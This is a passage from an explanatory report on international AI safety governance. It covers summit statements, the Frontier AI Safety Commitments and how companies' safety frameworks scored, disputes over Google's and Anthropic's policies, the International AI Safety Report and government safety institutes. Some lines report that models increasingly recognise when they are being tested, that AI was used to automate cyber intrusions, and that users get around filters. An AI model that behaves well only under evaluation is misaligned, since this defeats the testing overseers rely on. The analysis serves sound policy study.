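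Participants doubted that anyone could set such a number for frontier AI, since the models keep changing, have many uses and have few recorded accidents. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Several participants said it was difficult to translate between capability and risk. If a model raised a novice's chance of completing one step in making a pathogen from 5% to 15%, the risk to the public would also depend on how many people tried, whether the remaining steps stopped them, and how far the disease spread. Two governments could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the risk was severe. Even if they agreed on the risk, they would have to decide how much of it to accept, which is a value judgement.

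The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had urged countries to use the Paris summit to take the first joint steps towards standard thresholds, but the side event produced only a discussion. Afterwards, the OECD's list of open questions still included how to build consensus and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

The Seoul signatories do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds at the Paris or New Delhi summits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published in August, gives the final results of a survey of 166 experts that accompanied the OECD's consultation. It reports that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Companies' safety frameworks and the EU's AI Act do contain thresholds. The companies' choices overlap, and participants in Paris observed that developers often set thresholds for cyberattacks,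 for autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But a company can change its own thresholds without approval from any of the 27 governments.

### Why China did not join

China sent a delegation to Seoul that included officials. The participants' list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive spoke at the ministers' session. Of the 20 governments on the list, China was the only one that did not endorse the Ministerial Statement. It is not among the official signatories, and The Independent reported that it had not signed, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives had signed a ministerial statement.

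China is absent from the two leaders' texts because the hosts had not invited it to the leaders' session, much as Britain had left it out of the smaller session at Bletchley.

Brookings called China's reason for not signing the Seoul Declaration "not entirely clear" and suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to join arrangements it saw as promoting a Western view of AI governance. The missing signature is poor evidence of such reluctance, since China was not at the session that adopted the declaration. The suggestion fits the Ministerial Statement better. Ministers built on priorities that the leaders had discussed the day before without China, and gave a central role to AI safety institutes, which were then mostly projects of the United States and its partners.

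Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a consistent Chinese preference for inclusive international bodies that work by consensus. China Daily, a state newspaper, has written of China's absence from a "Western-led AI coalition" and of Chinese support for the UN as the main forum. Neither source explains the decision in Seoul. The UK government said only that China had joined the safety discussions and that it looked forward to more. Beijing does not seem to have given a reason publicly.

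China's other decisions make it unlikely that it refused to sign such statements in general. It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit Britain hosted, and in February 2025 it was one of 61 countries that signed the Paris statement, according to *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) from CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. Both texts had more signatories than the Seoul one, though Bletchley had only one more.

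The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' promises in Seoul, which include setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Beijing may also have objected to risk thresholds themselves, but Zhipu's signature is evidence against that. Brookings thought Beijing had probably approved the signing as a trial, to see what would happen if leading Chinese companies made such promises while the government did not.

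## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments and how companies have kept them

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined three days before the Paris summit opened, according to MLex (2025).

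The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes a reaction to the announcement from Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. He expected the commitments to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough for safety. For that to work, companies had to publish frameworks clear enough for outsiders to check, and then follow them.

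### What the companies promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. The first five deal with managing risk, the sixth with accountability and the last two with openness. The table summarises AGORA's copy of the text.

| Paragraph | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether to assess them before and during training, and whether to use outside testers' results |
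| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give examples | Where the thresholds lie and how far to consult its home government |
| III | To explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
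| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much to invest |
| VI | To keep the first five promises, and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources for them | Who has those roles |
| VII | To tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, and to share further details with trusted bodies such as its home government | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
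| VIII | To explain how outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise, which applies even if a company's competitors are less careful. But each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. A definition at the end of the text limits this freedom slightly, since under it, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If a company promises only to avoid "unacceptable" risk, nobody else can tell when it has broken that promise.

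Outside the numbered paragraphs, the companies also promised to follow current best practice, including having outside experts attack their models, protecting unreleased models from theft and publicly reporting what their models can and cannot do. They could change their approach as the science developed, but they had to publish their reasons.

### How a framework would apply to a hypothetical model

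Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps resemble those in real frameworks.

The developer's framework has a threshold for biological weapons, based on an OpenAI threshold that METR quotes. A model crosses it by giving novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Because "meaningful" is vague, the developer decides before testing that the model crosses the threshold if novices who use it complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless practice task as novices who do not.

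The developer recruits 100 people with basic scientific training. Half use the model, and half use only tools that existed in 2021. The test uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. People without the model complete 20% of the steps on average, and people with it complete 50%. That is 2.5 times as many, so the model has crossed the threshold.

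The developer may still release the model if its safeguards are good enough. Its framework requires it to protect the model's weights from theft and to stop the model from giving dangerous help. The developer considers the second requirement met if expert attackers get a harmful answer in fewer than 1% of attempts. In the first round of testing, they succeed in 40 of 1,000 attempts (4%), so the developer postpones the release and adds a second AI model to screen the answers. The attackers then succeed in 6 of 1,000 attempts (0.6%), so the developer can release the model as long as it keeps the screening in place.

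If no safeguard had brought the rate below 1%, Paragraph IV would have required the developer to withhold the model. A more capable model might be dangerous even before release, because someone could steal it. OpenAI therefore has a higher threshold, called Critical, at which it also requires safeguards during development.

The 1% target needs a justification. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, a person who tries 200 times has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.994²⁰⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer. The developer would therefore also have to detect and block people who keep trying, and estimate how much harm one successful answer could do.

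Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that none of the 12 published frameworks sets a measurable target of this kind for safeguards against misuse. Most also leave terms such as "meaningful uplift" undefined.

### Who has published a framework

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The table combines the official list of the first signatories with the record in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

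| | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung Electronics | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Joined in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | – | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies when they signed. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published its final framework in August, six months after the deadline. Stelling and colleagues credit all 12 companies with keeping the promise to publish, whether or not they met the deadline.

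IBM summarised its existing rules for AI but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. On the day of the announcement, Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, said the company looked forward to discussing its framework at the Paris summit. But both METR and Stelling et al. list Inflection among the six companies that have published nothing.

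The commitments have had the least visible effect in China. None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, has published a safety framework, so outsiders have learned little from Zhipu's signing in Seoul about how it decides whether a model is safe. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other Chinese developers, have neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

### What the frameworks contain

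In December 2025 METR compared the contents of the 12 frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models, accountability, rules for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
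| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Plans to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A company does not break the commitments just by lacking a capability threshold, since it may define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk. The missing conditions for halting are more serious, because Paragraph IV requires companies to say what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Only Cohere has no conditions for halting either development or release.

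METR's comparison shows which elements each company included, but a company can include all of them and still promise very little. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much each company had promised, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them against limits, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process.

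The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant that the company did not mention the subject, 50% meant that it covered the subject moderately well, and 100% meant that it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements about what a company "may consider". One researcher made the first assessment in three areas, a second did so for governance, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

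| Company | Overall score | Strongest area | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Governance, 49% | Analysis, 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | Treatment, 38% | Analysis, 28% |
| G42 | 24% | Governance, 38% | Identification, 17% |
| Meta | 21% | Analysis, 27% | Governance, 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Treatment, 27% | Governance, 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Treatment, 28% | Identification, 7% |
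| Amazon | 18% | Treatment, 23% | Identification, 11% |
| xAI | 16% | Identification, 22% | Treatment, 5% |
| Nvidia | 16% | Governance, 23% | Analysis, 11% |
| Magic | 11% | Analysis, 14% | Treatment, 8% |
| Naver | 10% | Governance, 18% | Identification and analysis, 7% each |
| Cohere | 8% | Treatment, 12% | Analysis, 5% |

The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best-scoring practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the gap with known methods. This was especially true of governance, where doing so would have brought a company to 75%, because banks and airlines have long used risk committees and internal audits.

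Paragraph II covers thresholds. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent, but none states the probability of harm it would accept. The harms they describe also differ widely in scale. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

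No company scored above 50% on its promise to halt. OpenAI would stop development at its Critical threshold but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may temporarily" shut down a system. Meta would stop if safeguards failed, but its threshold applies only when a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so Meta's model would not meet it if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

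The companies scored worst on several forms of outside scrutiny and internal challenge. Only Anthropic described in any detail a dedicated executive responsible for risk. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Low scores on outside scrutiny do not necessarily mean that a company broke the commitments, because it can satisfy Paragraph VIII by explaining that outsiders have little influence.

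SaferAI deliberately set a demanding standard, and the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so they may underrate a company with strong but undocumented practices. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, as it had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Even the order of the large developers depends on what a rating covers. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also rates companies' conduct and research, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The gaps common to all 12 frameworks are therefore better evidence than small differences in rank.

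Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study. xAI promised in its draft that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the final version it says only that it may give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. Its new version refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates, without giving a number. The new version also lets the company justify releasing a model by pointing out that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

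Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that the companies' internal practice may have stayed the same or even improved, but the companies had promised in Seoul to give public reasons when they changed their approach. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results in cyber evaluations exceeded thresholds in the company's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published the next month.

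There is less evidence about whether companies follow their policies. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), part of the scientific review that ministers commissioned at Bletchley, describes a study of earlier voluntary promises. The study found that companies had done the most to mark AI-generated content and the least to secure model weights. The first serious public dispute over the Seoul commitments was about when a company must publish its safety tests.

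### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published one because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model and would publish the results when it launched the finished product. But TIME later pointed out that Google had by then made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

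Google published a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. The card had only a short section on safety. On 28 April the company added a 17-page document detailing particular evaluations and reported significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Earlier that month, Fortune (2025) had asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google did not answer the question in its statement.

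On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter of complaint to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of breaking Paragraph VIII and asked it to do three things:

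- treat any model that the public can use as deployed
- publish a timetable for releasing safety reports on future models
- name the outside testers of each model and say when they tested it

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the British government's institute, AISI, and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, Google acknowledged that AISI had received the model only after its release.

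The commitments support Google on some points. They set no deadline for publishing test results, so Google did not clearly break them by taking 34 days to release the details. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model before release but lets them decide when outside evaluations are appropriate. Google is headquartered in the United States, so its home government under the commitments is the US government, and it had no explicit duty to give the model to AISI.

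The complaint under Paragraph VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part in assessing its models, but it did not name the testers until five months after the release, and only when a journalist asked. Calling the model "experimental" is also a poor defence. Although the commitments do not define deployment, the label does not make a model any safer for hundreds of millions of users. If the tests were complete before the release, as Doshi said, Google could have published at least a summary of them that day.

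Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4 when TIME wrote about the letter. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the campaign had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge

Google maintained that it had kept its promises, while Anthropic openly withdrew one. Anthropic had described its original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes that commitment.

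Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on every leading developer. If it paused alone, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

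Anthropic responded to this prisoner's dilemma by making its stricter promises conditional. It will try to meet its recommendations for the whole industry where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. To be confident of that, it needs a reliable way to check on competitors, which the Seoul commitments do not provide.

The new policy divides Anthropic's plans into those it will carry out whatever its competitors do and those it only recommends for the industry. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding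 safety goals and reports on whether it has met them.

Williams and Freund showed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, that the old pledge had been weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, but Anthropic had not corrected the impression that it would pause in any case. The old policy started from strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax, while the revised one starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

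Williams and Freund still saw a loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports.

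They argued for the change on the grounds that a promise Anthropic would not keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. The old policy also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the new reports and roadmap. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

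Anthropic explained its decision publicly, as it had promised in Seoul to do when it changed its approach. It is much less clear that the new policy satisfies Paragraph IV, under which a company must not proceed if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. The commitments let each company define its thresholds, so Anthropic could argue that its own now concern only the risk that its models add. But if every company defined its thresholds this way, each could release a dangerous model on the grounds that another had already done so.

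METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic revised its policy three more times in April and May 2026, reaching version 3.4.

### From voluntary commitment to law

Anthropic wrote in its new policy that the best solution was probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. In Seoul, Yoshua Bengio had already welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had said they laid a foundation for domestic regulation.

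Safety frameworks have since become part of the law in several places. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm). A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice and giving its framework to the EU's AI Office. Signatories must define levels of risk in measurable terms, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached, according to METR's comparison. The Seoul commitments also called for a way to tell when a model had breached a threshold, but did not assign any authority to check.

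California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish the frameworks that companies had promised, and to follow them, including when they use models internally. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. According to Williams and Freund, the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. They name New York's RAISE Act as another law that builds on companies' frameworks. The legal news service Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the RAISE Act would take effect on 1 January 2027.

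The main advantage of these laws is that a company cannot avoid them by declining to sign the Seoul commitments or by withdrawing from those commitments. Some companies may still end up with two sets of promises. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, two months before it loosened its voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive at that time. If regulators enforce only the compliance document, a company will not be fined for dropping a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

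California's approach also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer risks a fine if it promises outside tests "every six months" and misses one, so promising them "as appropriate" is safer. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's requirement for measurable levels of risk partly addresses the problem by giving companies less room to be vague.

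Even if California detected every violation, a $1 million fine alone would not deter a company that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model early.

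## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ministers agreed to support it. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it.

At first, no government had committed to a series of reports. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) provided for one report in two versions, both due in 2024, and asked the staff to explore options for later years. The second version came out in January 2025. The UK government then said it would keep running the secretariat, which handles the administration, until there was agreement on a long-term international home. AISI still provided the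 secretariat for the February 2026 edition, together with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Bengio advises.

| Edition | Published | Experts involved | Who nominated the advisory panel | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Paris |
| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | New Delhi |

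Bengio's team also published two shorter updates between the full reports. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

### How an edition is written

The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. For the second edition there were more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to the senior advisers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say they used the feedback "where appropriate", so reviewers could not insist on changes.

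Governments take part through the advisory panel, which must meet at least twice for each edition. The 30 countries on the first two panels were the 28 from Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Some governments nominated officials and others chose outsiders. The American member worked at the Department of Commerce, the Chinese member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Japanese member at Sony. Members also pass information between the report's writers and their own countries. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, described his role as a conduit to Irish AI experts.

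Bengio has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. He wrote in his foreword to the interim report that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. Britain still has some influence, because it owns the copyright and its officials collect the panel's comments and advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. AISI's job also includes testing frontier models, so it has an interest in how seriously governments take the risks.

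The reviewers of the International AI Safety Report include developers whose products it assesses. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions. OpenAI is listed only for the second, and the Chinese developer Zhipu only for the first.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The writers may explain that filters block some dangerous requests and that users can get around them, but they may not say that a government should require filters. They do not always follow this rule. In the chapter on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues give mild advice, writing that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance" that includes supporting open research and limiting the spread of offensive tools.

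### Disagreement and the comparison with climate science

The report has to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) recorded that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

When a panel member objects to the text itself, Bengio and the secretariat first try to bring the panel to agreement. If they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report ends with a section called "Differing views". Neither of the full reports lists such a section in its table of contents.

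The UK government said best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the rules. The IPCC, which the UN set up to review climate science, gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long technical chapters, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend to make sure the delegates' wording matches the chapters.

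Suppose a draft says that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and one government wants it to say they "may" use it. At the IPCC, delegates would have to find wording that every government accepted and the scientists could defend. For the AI report, Bengio could keep the original sentence and offer that government's panel member a footnote.

The IPCC's method is slow, and a single government can hold out for weaker language, but a government that has approved every line finds it hard to dispute the science later. Bengio's team produced the interim report in about six months, and no government could veto any of it. But no government has to endorse the findings either, and each edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

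### What the editions found

The interim report described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science" and the methods for reducing risk as limited. For instance, developers could not explain why a model produced a particular answer.

The second full edition drew on more evidence than the first. It reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In one study, a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control, but that the relevant abilities were improving.

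Safety testing had become less reliable because models more often recognised when they were being tested. A model that behaves well only during a test can pass it and still be dangerous after release. Bengio and colleagues warned that testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This problem weakens testing, the main remedy governments chose at Bletchley and Seoul.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, said that systems could complete some tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, since a model may sometimes finish a long task that it usually fails.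 But a minister who read only the press release would think the systems more reliable than the scientists did.

The second edition is narrower than the first, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier and leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which each had a section in 2025. Bengio explained that he wanted to complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel. The change also moved the report back towards the Bletchley agenda that unions and campaigners had criticised, although the report still covers some present harms, such as fraud with AI-generated content.

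### How the assessment of cyberattacks changed

In May 2024 the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers that "could emerge" as models improved, and noted that researchers disagreed about how likely it was.

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated that earlier advances in AI models' programming ability had already produced more evidence of cyber risk. OpenAI had just announced much better programming results from a new model, o3. According to the report, there was not yet enough information to confirm or rule out major new dangers from o3.

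A year later, Bengio and colleagues found "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups were actively using AI in their operations. Underground markets were selling ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

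The International AI Safety Report also states that, in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted. The executive summary refers instead to 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which is a stronger claim. That share can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a real program contains.

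Other results were less impressive. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved none of the problems in a professional one. Agents lost track of what they had done during long attacks and failed to recover from simple mistakes. As of December 2025, the report's cutoff for evidence, nobody had reported a real-world attack that AI carried out entirely without human help.

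Recorded cyberattacks had increased, but Bengio and colleagues did not conclude that AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall. Better detection could explain part of the increase. Much of the evidence about attackers came from AI companies and security firms, whose reports rarely show what an attacker could have done without AI.

Between 2024 and 2026, the debate among experts therefore shifted from whether AI-enabled hacking would become a serious problem to how much AI added to attacks that were already happening and whether it helped attackers more than defenders. An AI tool that finds software flaws is useful to both, but a hospital or a power company needs assurance that the tool is reliable before installing it, while an attacker can try it and see whether it works.

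### Which governments backed it

A government backs an edition of the report by nominating someone to the panel and letting its name appear, rather than by signing a political text as it would at a summit.

China had a nominee for all three editions, while the United States had one for the first two but is not on the list for the third. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the second full edition and then declined to sign the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether the United States objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international efforts of this kind.

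All 29 other countries remained. Bengio's office claimed the backing of "more than 30 countries and international organisations", but the published list exceeds 30 only if the EU, the OECD and the UN are counted.

The American decision had little effect on the science, since researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon helped write the second edition and the largest American developers reviewed it. The political loss was greater, because the first two editions gave Washington and Beijing a description of the risks that both had helped to shape, shared information of the kind that helps in a stag hunt. Under the IPCC's rules, American opposition could have held up the summary altogether.

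### Influence on governments

The summits regularly included the report on their programmes. Ministers at Seoul discussed the interim version and wanted the final one ready for Paris. Ministers from the host countries have also written forewords, which show how easily a government can fit the findings to its own priorities. In the 2026 foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, stressed inclusion and fair access to data and computing power, subjects that the report mostly did not cover.

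An effect on law is harder to find. The EU had passed its AI Act before the first full edition appeared. California's SB 53 builds on safety frameworks, which companies had begun to publish before Bengio's team had written anything. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed the new legal requirements among the year's developments, so in this case the report followed the legislation. Any influence on legislators would also be hard to trace, because the report makes no recommendations for them to copy.

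The clearest sign of the report's influence is an idea that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened. The UN's scientific panel described much the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the similarity reflects his own influence at least as much as the report's.

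Bengio expects the influence to be gradual. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that he did not expect treaties from the New Delhi summit, but that informal coordination at such meetings helps.

### Whether a yearly report can keep up

The most common practical objection is that the technology changes faster than a yearly report can describe it. The first edition was already out of date when it appeared in January 2025, because writing had finished on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI had since announced its o3 results. Bengio added a note saying that AI had gained new abilities since the assessments were written.

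The gap widened over the following year. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming tasks that agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about 30 minutes. An official still relying on the first edition at the end of 2025 would have underestimated this ability at least threefold.

The writers accepted the criticism. In an October 2025 opinion piece for Transformer, they said the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". They responded by publishing the two updates that autumn, which shortened the longest gap between publications from about a year to less than nine months.

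Publishing more often does not help when the underlying studies are slow, as can happen with trials of whether AI helps novices with tasks related to biological weapons. Early trials found little or no effect, but Bengio and colleagues noted that these had small samples and quickly went out of date as models improved, and that a more recent study had found that AI helped substantially. An update can report such a result sooner, but only after researchers have run the experiment, and by then developers may have released a more capable model.

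## AI safety institutes and their international network

AISI runs the secretariat for Bengio's report, but its main work is testing frontier models. The British government set up its predecessor, a £100 million taskforce, in the spring of 2023. At the Bletchley summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first body of its kind, and kept Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. Ministers wanted the institute to combine the authority of a government with the speed and expertise of a private company.

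Other governments followed, mostly with less money. The figures below cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Government | Institute began | Published funding or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | S$10 million a year |
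| South Korea | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff, as planned |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

AISI is a research organisation inside the government, not a regulator. It belonged to the technology department until July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished that department and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move gave AISI no new powers over companies, so it still cannot demand a model from them, delay a release or fine anyone.

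### Access by agreement

AISI therefore tests unreleased models only if their developers let it. The companies at Bletchley had recognised that such testing was important but had not explicitly promised access, and progress was slow at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had still not shared their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

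Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. According to their summary, copied on Longterm Wiki, they had access for a limited period and shared their findings with Anthropic. By February 2026 AISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release.

When a developer declines to share a model before release, AISI can still test it afterward, as it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any warning then comes after the public already has the model. AISI may also have to test with the developer's safety filters switched on, which hide some of what the model can do. AISI loses less with an open-weight model, because it can download and run its own copy. A developer that declines loses little beyond some goodwill.

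The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can request documents, evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### A simulated attack on a company network

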